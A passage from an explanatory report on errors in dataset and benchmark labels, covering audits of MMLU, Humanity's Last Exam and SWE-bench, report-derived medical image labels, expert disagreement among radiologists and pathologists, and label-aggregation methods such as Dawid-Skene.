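Northcutt and colleagues left out all 1,488 images when they calculated "corrected" accuracy. That is sensible for a study of clear mistakes, but Article 10(3) also calls for complete and representative data, and images with several objects, or with something unexpected in them, are common in practice. A provider that deletes them all gets a cleaner data set that resembles the real world less. The researchers also found a few corrections that were wrong even though all five workers had agreed on them.

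### Benchmarks for language models

Most tests of language models are sets of questions with an answer key, which serves as the labels. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to virology. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They found errors in more than 9% of them. After weighting for the number of questions in each subject, the estimated error rate for the whole of MMLU is 6.49%.

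The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key, often to quite simple questions. Many faults probably arose when a program copied questions from textbooks and websites. In college chemistry, for instance, part of a long question sometimes ended up as the first answer option. Other questions lacked context, such as an econometrics question that refers to an "equation 16" it does not include. The law questions assume American law without specifying the jurisdiction, so some of their answers are wrong for a European user.

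The experts did not always agree on whether a question contained an error. Cohen's kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The 57% figure is therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up fifteen older benchmarks, using random subsets of many of them. They had several language models answer every question, then inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, they removed 26 as badly written and changed the answer to one. Those 27 problems are 9% of the set, although their text puts GSM8K's error rate at 5%. They also removed five of 200 common-sense questions. In another set, the answer key gives 2 as the number of bags of cookies in an arithmetic problem, although the problem's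 text gives the number as 14.

These counts are minimums too, because nobody checked the questions where every model's answer matched the key. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes a similar audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets, with the same limitation. The model's developers reviewed the questions that at least one strong model missed and removed 3,634 of 69,168, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across sets. Translated benchmarks were especially at risk because translation can change which answer is correct.

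Other researchers find likely errors with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. They flag questions that strong models miss and weak models get right. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. According to the paper, developers also copy errors into new benchmarks when they build them from old ones.

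### Tests made of questions that models fail

Many recent benchmarks consist of items that current models get wrong, because developers want tests that stay difficult. But a model also "fails" when it answers correctly and the key is wrong. Guo measured how much this matters by running 103 image classifiers on ImageNet, where the relabelling shows which labels are bad:

- Among all images, 11.1% of the labels are wrong.
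- Among the images that one ordinary classifier gets wrong, 28% are.
- Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong, 61% are.

The arithmetic is simple. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of all items that survive the selection, and *c* the share of wrongly labelled items that survive it, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

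θ = π*c* / *f*

When only images that all 66 classifiers got wrong are kept, *f* is 3.8%. This selection keeps about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images but fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labelled ones. The error rate therefore rises from 11% to 61% solely because of which images are chosen, with no change to the labels. For this reason, an error rate measured on items that models failed is not comparable to one from a random sample, such as MMLU's 6.49%.

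Later human selection can undo the effect. ImageNet-A was built from images that an earlier classifier misclassified, but people then kept only those that clearly showed a single object. One annotator, working without seeing the labels, found that 10% of a sample was mislabeled, no more than in ImageNet itself.

**Humanity's Last Exam** is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. The organisers generally accepted a question only if leading models could not answer it, and they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology questions with human reviewers and AI analysis. It found that about 29% of the answers to those questions were wrong or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology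 answers are wrong*.

The organisers arrived at lower figures. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe two audits of 200 questions each in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. For these audits, students from leading American universities solved the questions in full. The organisers estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public set. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute with FutureHouse may therefore be about how many reviewers must object before a question counts as wrong. The organisers add that some answers rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience and do not appear in the literature. If so, outsiders have no way to check those answers.

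In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with outside specialists, AI models and in-house experts at Alibaba. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the total, but about half of them had valid answers. In those cases, the problem lay elsewhere or the reviewers could not settle it.

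**SWE-bench Verified** contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model's code passes if it satisfies hidden tests, which serve as the labels. Three experts had approved each problem in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Most of the faulty tests required something that the problem did not mention. One test required a function with a particular name, so correct code that used another name failed.

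The audit found flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems it covered, all of which a strong model had struggled with. At least 16% of the full 500 are therefore flawed, but the audit did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all tasks. A separate review, with five engineers per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The company has an interest in the result, since tests that reject correct code make its models look worse than they are. But the engineers also found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so incomplete code could pass and make models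 look better than they are.

### Do the errors change which model comes out best?

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 image classifiers on ImageNet with the original and the corrected labels, and the ranking stayed much the same. On the 1,428 corrected images alone, however, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Large models seem to learn the systematic mistakes in the labels better than small ones do, which raises their scores on the original test labels.

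So few images cannot decide the overall ranking, but in a data set with more errors they could. Let *N* be the share of test items whose labels needed correcting, *A*_C a model's accuracy on those items after correction, and *A*_B its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

*A* = *N* · *A*_C + (1 − *N*) · *A*_B

ResNet-18 does better on the corrected items, while ResNet-50, a larger relative, does better on the rest. *N*, the share of corrected items, is 2.9% in ImageNet. Randomly removing correctly labelled images gradually raised *N*, and ResNet-18 moved ahead at about 9%. At that point the corrected items have about a tenth of the weight of the others, so ResNet-18's lead on them must be about ten times as large as ResNet-50's lead on the rest. A company that chose between the two using the uncorrected labels would still have picked ResNet-50.

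The experiment probably exaggerates how far NASNet falls. A ResNet-50 model chose the suspected label errors and proposed the replacement labels, which favors models that make similar predictions. This cannot explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50. The higher error rates found later also do not show that the real ranking is wrong, because the experts' review implies that about 5% of ImageNet's labels have a clear replacement, which is still below 9%.

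Results for language models are similar. Zhai and colleagues found that revising Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by about 8 to 12 percentage points but did not change the order of the seven models in their main table. On the revised questions alone, scores rose by 30 to 40 points and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the reviewers used disagreement between models and the answer key to help find faulty questions.

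Gema and colleagues report larger changes in MMLU's worst subjects. In virology, one version of Llama 3.1 went from 16th to first once they dropped the faulty questions, but the 16th place comes from a longer list of models. Among the ten models in both rankings, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, and the best of the ten models answered three more of them correctly than the worst. The old ranking was unreliable, but 43 questions are too few to establish a new one.

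Wrong labels can also hide real faults in a model. In most of the fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, bad questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. Developers had tended to attribute the last few percentage points of error to such noise and move on to harder tests. With the bad questions removed, the leading models of January 2025 still made mistakes on simple tasks. When asked which of two events happened second, three of them named the first event more than 85% of the time. A provider that blames its system's remaining errors on the labels without checking could miss such a fault.

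## How reliable are labels made by medical experts?

Medical labels can be unreliable even though they depend on doctors' expertise, which the crowd workers who labelled ImageNet did not need. Many of the largest medical data sets contain only labels that a program extracted from doctors' written reports. When doctors label the images themselves, they often disagree, and for one type of biopsy result they match an expert panel less than half the time. Other labels are accurate but record the wrong thing, such as the cost of a patient's care when the model is supposed to predict how much care the patient needs.

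### Labels extracted from reports

ChestX-ray14, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017, contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A program, rather than a person looking at the images, assigned the labels. It searched the radiologists' reports for keywords linked to 14 findings and tried to recognise negations.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner drew 50 films at random for each label and checked only whether each film showed what the label said. Oakden-Rayner applied two rules, a permissive one that accepted any label the film could plausibly support and a stricter one closer to normal clinical practice. The creators of the data set had tested their labeling program on a different collection, and most of their accuracy estimates were higher than Oakden-Rayner's.

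| Label | Creators' estimate of labels that are right | Confirmed, permissive rule | Confirmed, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
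| Emphysema | none given | 14% | 10% |

The emphysema label did so badly because the program matched the word correctly each time, but the word has two meanings. In 86% of the films with this label, the patient had air trapped under the skin, which doctors call subcutaneous emphysema, rather than the lung disease.

The figure for pneumothorax looks good, but 80% of the positive films showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among films without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right, though that group must have contained only 10 to 15 films. A model could do well on such data by detecting the tube, but miss untreated patients.

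With one reader and 50 films per label, most of these percentages could be off by about ten points either way. They also cover only the findings the program recorded, and Oakden-Rayner noticed many hernias it had missed.

Oakden-Rayner also reviewed 714 studies from MURA, a set of arm and shoulder X-rays that radiologists had labeled "normal" or "abnormal" while reading them for patient care. The radiologists had correctly labeled 80% of the abnormal studies (the labels' sensitivity) and 75% of the normal ones (their specificity). They had caught 92% of fractures but only 60% of worn joints. The dataset's creators had not defined "abnormal", and some radiologists may have considered a worn joint normal for an older patient.

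### What radiologists leave out of their reports

Even a perfect reading of a report can produce a wrong label for the image. A program labelled CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, but radiologists labelled its 500 test studies by hand in two ways. Five labelled the images by majority vote, and another labelled the studies using only the "impression", the summary in each written report.

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared the two sets of labels. Across eight conditions, Cohen's kappa averaged between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted findings that the report reader had marked as uncertain. For an enlarged heart it was at most 0.34. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found several causes:

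- **Omissions.** Intensive-care patients have many X-rays, and radiologists do not always mention an enlarged heart that has not changed. In 101 of the 500 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart and the report reader recorded none.
- **Extra knowledge.** One report described "decreased pulmonary edema", meaning less fluid in the lungs than on an earlier film. The image readers had no earlier film and saw no edema.
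- **Different instructions.** The report reader marked only the most specific condition, while the image readers marked every condition they saw. This probably explains most of the 223 studies in which only the image readers recorded a widening of the central chest.
- **Mistakes and thresholds.** Some films were borderline, and at least one report had missed fluid that was there.

The different instructions lower the average kappa, so the average overstates how much the radiologists disagreed about patients. The other causes would remain in any data set built from reports, and they produce errors in both directions. *VisualCheXbert* found many conditions missing from reports. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes 194 studies out of 1,000 in which the report indicated an abnormality but image reviewers found none.

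The right label depends on the product. Software that tracks a patient over several days could use the "decreased edema" label, but with that label, software that reads one film at a time would have to learn to detect something that most of a panel of five radiologists could not see.

### How accurate are language models at extracting labels?

Language models read reports better than the older programs, which mislabel up to 10% of findings according to *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025). In that study, OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 98.1% to 99.0% of labels correctly from reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. But it got every label right in only 74% to 86% of the reports, because small error rates add up across labels. If a report has 20 labels and each has a 99% chance of being right, all 20 will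 be right only about 82% of the time.

*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared people and programs on 2,923 reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The reports followed a template with 14 fields.

| Method | Fields wrong | Time for all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Eight radiologists (pooled) | 0.5% | about 32 hours |
| Fixed rules | 1.5% | almost none |
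| Language models alone (median of 22) | 1.2% | 6.7 hours |
| Rules, with a language model where they fail (median) | 0.2% | 1 hour |

The best models matched the radiologists' error rate of 0.5%, while the worst got 14.8% of fields wrong. The combined method had an advantage because the researchers treated the rules' output as correct wherever it fitted the template. They checked 400 of those entries and found no mistakes, so the advantage was probably small. Free-text reports are harder to label.

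In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 free-text reports from CT-RATE, a large public set of chest CT scans. GPT-5.4's labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones. For lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes, only 79.4% matched, and this finding accounts for about a third of all disagreements. Some reports seem to have been labeled positive just because they mentioned small lymph nodes.

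Radiologists then reviewed samples of the disagreements. They sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 lymphadenopathy cases but in 72 of 97 other cases. As with MNIST, replacing every disputed label with GPT-5.4's would therefore have added errors as well as fixing them. A majority vote of three language models matched the radiologists' own labels more closely than GPT-5.4 alone did.

Another option is to let a model label the reports on which it is confident and send the rest to experts. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) automated the labeling of 55% to 90% of reports this way. Findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain were the hardest to learn.

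All these studies treat the report as the truth, so they do not measure the omissions that Jain and colleagues found. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, asked 17 chest radiologists to judge extracted labels against the images. Three radiologists reviewed each of 1,000 X-rays, and for 619 of the X-rays the majority did not fully accept the labels. This result is much less reassuring than 99% accuracy on the report text, although it is not an error rate, because the researchers counted "agree mostly" as disagreement and deliberately chose many X-rays with several findings.

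The radiologists also differed among themselves. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.75 or more for most findings but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, the cloudiness that pneumonia can cause. These figures probably overstate agreement, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority that included that radiologist's own vote. The final benchmark contains only films for which at least two of the three radiologists fully accepted the labels, so it leaves out many difficult films.

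### A small error rate can ruin a test

If a disease is rare, even a few false positives among the test labels can make a good model look very poor. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, using 10,000 artificial cases.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A language model labels all 100 correctly but has a specificity of 90%, so it also labels 90 of the 900 healthy patients as ill. The test set now has 190 positive labels. A perfect diagnostic model finds the 100 real cases, and its sensitivity appears to be 100/190, or 53%. If *d* is the share of patients who are ill and *s* is the labeller's specificity, the apparent sensitivity of a perfect model is

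*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*))

With a specificity of 99%, the perfect model would still appear to miss 8% of cases. (The paper's abstract pairs the 53% with a specificity of 95%, which would in fact give 69%.)

The simulation assumes that the diagnostic model and the labeller make mistakes independently. A model that has learned the labeller's mistakes from its training data will instead look better than it is. A provider that knows only the error rate of its test labels therefore cannot tell whether its reported accuracy is too low or too high.

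### Eye specialists and adjudication

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues studied what happens when specialists discuss their disagreements instead of voting. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs, 1,813 of which were clear enough to use. They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until all three gave it the same grade.

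Each specialist alone had caught 74% to 82% of the cases that this consensus graded as moderate or worse, and their majority vote had caught 88%. The specialists agreed on the other 25 of the 210 cases only after discussion, and in 22 of these the majority had seen no disease at all. Overall, the discussion changed 113 of the majority's grades, 97 of them upward. The majority's errors were therefore systematic, since most of its wrong grades were too low. A majority vote produces this kind of error when one specialist spots a tiny lesion and two overlook it.

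Three less specialised ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. Their majority grade differed from the consensus in 193 cases, which one of the retina specialists then examined. In 69 of these, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 disagreements were about whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact such as dust on the lens, and 30 were about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a bleed.

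Looking again can settle whether a doctor overlooked a bulge. But the retina specialists also found that the official definitions did not always separate one grade from the next, so they had to agree on more precise definitions. They said that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. Some of the original grades were therefore mistakes, while others became wrong only when the specialists refined the definitions.

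Adjudication also changed the measured gap between a new model and an older one. Krause and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. The older model, retrained on sharper images, scored 0.978 against the majority vote and 0.960 against the adjudicated consensus. The new model scored 0.986 against both. Its lead was about three times as large against the consensus, so a developer who had used the majority vote might have dismissed the improvement as negligible.

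Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time. Krause and colleagues adjudicated the test set and 3,737 images for tuning the model, but none of the 1.67 million training images. At one minute per image, three specialists would need a total of about 83,000 hours to grade the whole training set, or some 50 years of full-time work for one person, not counting time to discuss cases. With the adjudicated tuning set, the new model performed about as well as individual specialists. It also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design than the earlier model, so nobody can tell how much adjudication contributed.

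What is "possible" under Article 10(3) depends on the number of labels. A provider of such software would have a good reason not to adjudicate a million training images, but would struggle to justify leaving a test set of 2,000 images unadjudicated.

### Pathologists and breast biopsies

Doctors usually treat a biopsy as the definitive test for cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared diagnoses by 115 pathologists in eight US states with those of a panel of three leading experts. Each pathologist diagnosed 60 cases from a pool of 240, and 75.3% of the resulting 6,900 diagnoses matched the panel's.

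The next table compares these results with figures that *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports for pathologists who reread the same material months later.

| Panel's diagnosis | Agreed with the panel | Agreed with their own earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | not given |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 53% |
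| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to a milk duct) | 84% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |

A pathologist who diagnoses atypia is about as likely to disagree with their own earlier opinion as with the panel. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from borderline slides that the same person can read either way, and choosing better pathologists would not remove it.

The overall figure of 75.3% doesn't mean a quarter of breast biopsy diagnoses are wrong. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and carcinoma in situ, which are harder to classify. The pathologists also saw only one slide per case and had no standard definitions.

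The panel did not have direct access to the truth either. Its members all agreed on 180 of the 240 cases at first, and they settled the rest in meetings that took four full days. In 17 of the cases they discussed, their final diagnosis differed from the 115 pathologists' most common one. The panel may have been right in all 17, but nothing in the study could prove it.

### Intensive-care consultants

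Disagreement between experts carries over into models trained on their labels. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six values such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 cases from another data set. In half of these cases, the patient left intensive care alive within an hour, and in the rest, the patient died within that time.

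The average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.26. They agreed slightly more on the patients who died (0.28) than on those who left alive (0.21). The model trained on one consultant's labels was the least likely to discharge patients and two others were the most likely, so a hospital that bought such a model would unknowingly adopt one consultant's habits.

Sixty cases are very few for training a model, so part of the disagreement may come from the small sample rather than the consultants. Few of the labels were E, which made deaths especially hard to predict.

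The study also tested pooling the labels. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.25 out of 1 on the real outcomes. A model trained on the vote of only those consultants whose labels were "learnable", meaning that a model could reproduce them well, scored 0.44. Both scores are poor, since always predicting "A" would have scored 0.5. Learnability is also a doubtful test of quality, because a model can easily reproduce the labels of a consultant who consistently applies a wrong rule. Statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability offer another way to combine labels.

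### When can an outcome serve as the reference standard?

Researchers can check a label against an outcome, such as a biopsy result or the patient's condition a year later, instead of relying on another reading of the same image. The outcome has to measure what the label describes. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a lump on a mammogram is cancer. Discharge from intensive care is less suitable because doctors decide when it happens, and they may discharge a patient partly because they need the bed. Death is a clearer outcome, but treatment affects it. If doctors save a patient whom a model correctly rated as very ill, the rating looks wrong when compared with the outcome.

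Outcomes can also be inconclusive. In *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, 46 of 766 biopsies (6%) found tissue of uncertain potential to become cancer, and the patients needed further tests or surgery. A later result may not settle an earlier label. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten difficult biopsies after which surgeons removed more tissue and found no atypical cells. The original biopsies may still have contained atypical cells and removed all of them.

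A more serious problem arises when only some patients get the test. Doctors do not usually biopsy women whose mammograms look clear, so a data set of biopsied patients leaves most of those women out. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women have cancer. A program flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy women, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%. Doctors biopsy everyone it flagged and one in ten of the others:

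| | All women: cancer | All women: healthy | Biopsied: cancer | Biopsied: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

Among the biopsied women, the program detected 80 of 82 cancers and cleared 81 of 171 healthy women, giving an apparent sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 47%. These percentages may be misleading even though every biopsy result is correct.

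If the doctors biopsied a random tenth of the unflagged women, the developer can count each of them ten times and recover the true figures. If they chose women who had other worrying signs, this correction works only if those signs are in the data. Doctors will rarely biopsy healthy-looking patients just to help a developer, so developers usually rely on follow-up instead and count a woman as healthy if she has no diagnosis after a year or two. Follow-up covers many more women, but it misclassifies those with slow-growing cancers and loses track of those who move away.

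Hiring data have the same gap, since rejected applicants never get a performance review.

### When cost stands in for need

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described a well-known case of a label that measures the wrong thing. An American hospital used an algorithm to pick patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how much care the patient needed, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts.

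Sicker people generally cost more to treat. But *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* explains that Black patients faced barriers to getting care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm treated this lower spending as a sign of better health. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that removing the distortion would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not hold elsewhere, although health systems widely use similar algorithms.

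*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this "label bias" and suggests asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate substitute for patients' outcomes or needs. An auditor who checked the costs against the hospital's bills would find nothing wrong, as with the hiring labels. A provider has to compare the label with a more direct measure of need, separately for each group of patients.

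Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm, so better labels were possible in this case. But a more direct measure can have a milder form of the same fault. For example, a count of diagnosed illnesses reflects need more closely than cost does, but it still underestimates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

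## If experts disagree, is anyone wrong?

A more direct measure of patients' needs showed that the cost labels were wrong. Borderline cases often have no such measure, and competent experts read them differently. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope, judged whether each of 73 growths was a skin cancer or a common wart. They split three to three on five of them. A data set with one label per growth must label each of these five as either cancer or wart, and three of the specialists will disagree either way.

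Whether such a label is an error depends on what labels are for. Researchers have traditionally assumed that every item has a true label, so three of the six specialists must be mistaken. Others hold that both readings may be reasonable and that a single label discards useful information. One can also judge a label against written instructions, so that it is wrong only if it departs from them.

### One true label per item

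*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) traces the assumption of a single true label through standard machine learning textbooks. Under this assumption, disagreement is noise around the truth. Plank (2022), who criticizes the assumption in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, still finds it reasonable where people largely agree, for example on whether an image contains a bird.

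If there is a true label, disagreement helps to show which annotators are unreliable. The difficulty is circular, because one needs the true labels to measure the annotators' reliability and their reliability to work out the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated both together, for medical records in which nobody knew the patient's true response. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the two steps that their method alternates between, which are steps 2 and 3 here:

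1. Start with a rough guess, such as the share of annotators who chose each label for an item.
2. Treat these shares as probabilities of the true label. Use them to estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gives each answer when a given label is true.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

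With two possible labels, step 3 uses the formula

P(positive | answers) = π*A* / (π*A* + (1 − π)*B*)

Here π is the share of cases that are positive. *A* is the probability of the graders' answers if the case is positive, and *B* is their probability if it is negative.

Suppose that 10% of cases are positive and that three graders each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Two call a case positive and one calls it negative. The probability of these three votes is *A* = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the case is positive, and *B* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it is negative. The probability that the case is positive is therefore 0.0128 / (0.0128 + 0.0081), or about 61%.

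| Graders who say "positive" | Probability that the case is positive |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 98% |
| 2 of 3 | 61% |
| 1 of 3 | 4% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.1% |

A majority vote would record the two-to-one case as positive, although 39% of such cases are negative. Among 10,000 patients, it would label about 240 healthy people as ill on a two-to-one vote. Dawid and Skene's method instead counts this case as 0.61 of a positive and 0.39 of a negative when it next estimates the graders' error rates.

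It can also give a better grader more weight. If the grader who said "negative" had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the probability would fall to 26%, and that grader's label would outweigh the other two.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared majority vote with Dawid–Skene in a simulation with 12 annotators, two of whom did worse than chance. With three annotators per item, majority vote scored 0.812 and Dawid–Skene 0.882. Replacing the two bad annotators with mediocre ones reduced Dawid–Skene's lead from seven points to about three, so it helps most when annotators differ widely in quality.

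The annotators' answers alone do not show whether the labels are reversed. Swapping "positive" and "negative" throughout, and assuming that the good annotators are usually wrong, fits the data just as well. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that the user must therefore assume that some particular annotator is informative.

### When graders share a mistake

The formula multiplies the graders' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that a version of this assumption is demanding because it requires that the chance of a mistake not depend on the item's content. Medical images often violate that condition, because when one doctor overlooks a lesion, others usually do too.

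Suppose that the two graders who said "positive" trained together and always give the same answer, so their two votes carry no more information than one. Then *A* becomes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and *B* becomes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that the case is positive is 16%. A provider that wrongly assumed the two graders were independent would calculate 61% and label a patient who is probably healthy as ill.

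Shared mistakes also distort estimates of which graders are reliable. If two graders miss the same kind of lesion, they agree with each other, and a third grader who sees it looks unreliable.

AI annotators can also agree on a wrong label. The rate at which two models are both wrong cannot exceed the lower of their individual error rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) estimates this ceiling with the Dawid–Skene method and compares it with the actual rate of joint mistakes, counted using known answers. The estimated ceiling can be lower than the actual rate, because the method can treat agreement on a falsehood as evidence that it is true. A provider that has several similar models label its data therefore cannot rely on their agreement to find the errors.

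A later model, GLAD, relaxes the assumption by giving each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β. The probability of a correct label is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

In a model that accounts for both annotator ability and item easiness, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1. The model therefore allows for items so hard that everyone is guessing, but it can't detect a false rule that all the annotators learned.

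### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* against looking for a single correct answer, at least where annotators have to interpret something. In their experiments, people read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms. One sentence said that patients who had received a contrast agent showed signs of a disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not say which the sentence expressed. All the annotators agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. The amount of disagreement shows how clearly a sentence expresses a relation, and a single label per sentence loses this information.

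Medical experts were no more accurate overall than crowd workers in this task (79% against 81%). The experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence did not state them. A similar problem affected the X-ray reports written by people who had seen earlier films.

Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their example sentences do not support so broad a claim. It can be unclear whether a sentence describes cause and effect, but whether a growth will spread does not depend on how pathologists vote.

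Plank takes a more moderate view, distinguishing errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation". Plank uses this term for plausible differences that arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure or several answers are correct. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes the same distinction based on the reasons for a label. Sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faulty software are bad reasons, and developers can reduce them, but real ambiguity remains however well they run the project.

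Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to test which account fits a data set. They write annotator *i*'s own truth about item *j* as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the shared interpretation and δᵢⱼ is a stable personal difference. If the personal differences are negligible, the item has one truth for everyone.

They applied the test to data from *VariErr NLI* by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024). Four annotators labelled 500 items, each a pair of texts, by whether one text follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. They later judged one another's labels. Whether a judge accepted a label varied about as much between judges (a standard deviation of 1.08) as between items (0.97), and some pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's labels more than others did (0.48). If disagreement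 came mainly from hard items, acceptance would have depended mostly on the item.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better. A mixture seems to fit these figures at least as well. With only four judges, much of the variation between them could also be because some were stricter. The researchers warn that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. The test can show that disagreement has a pattern, but not that both sides are right.

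### Labels as distributions

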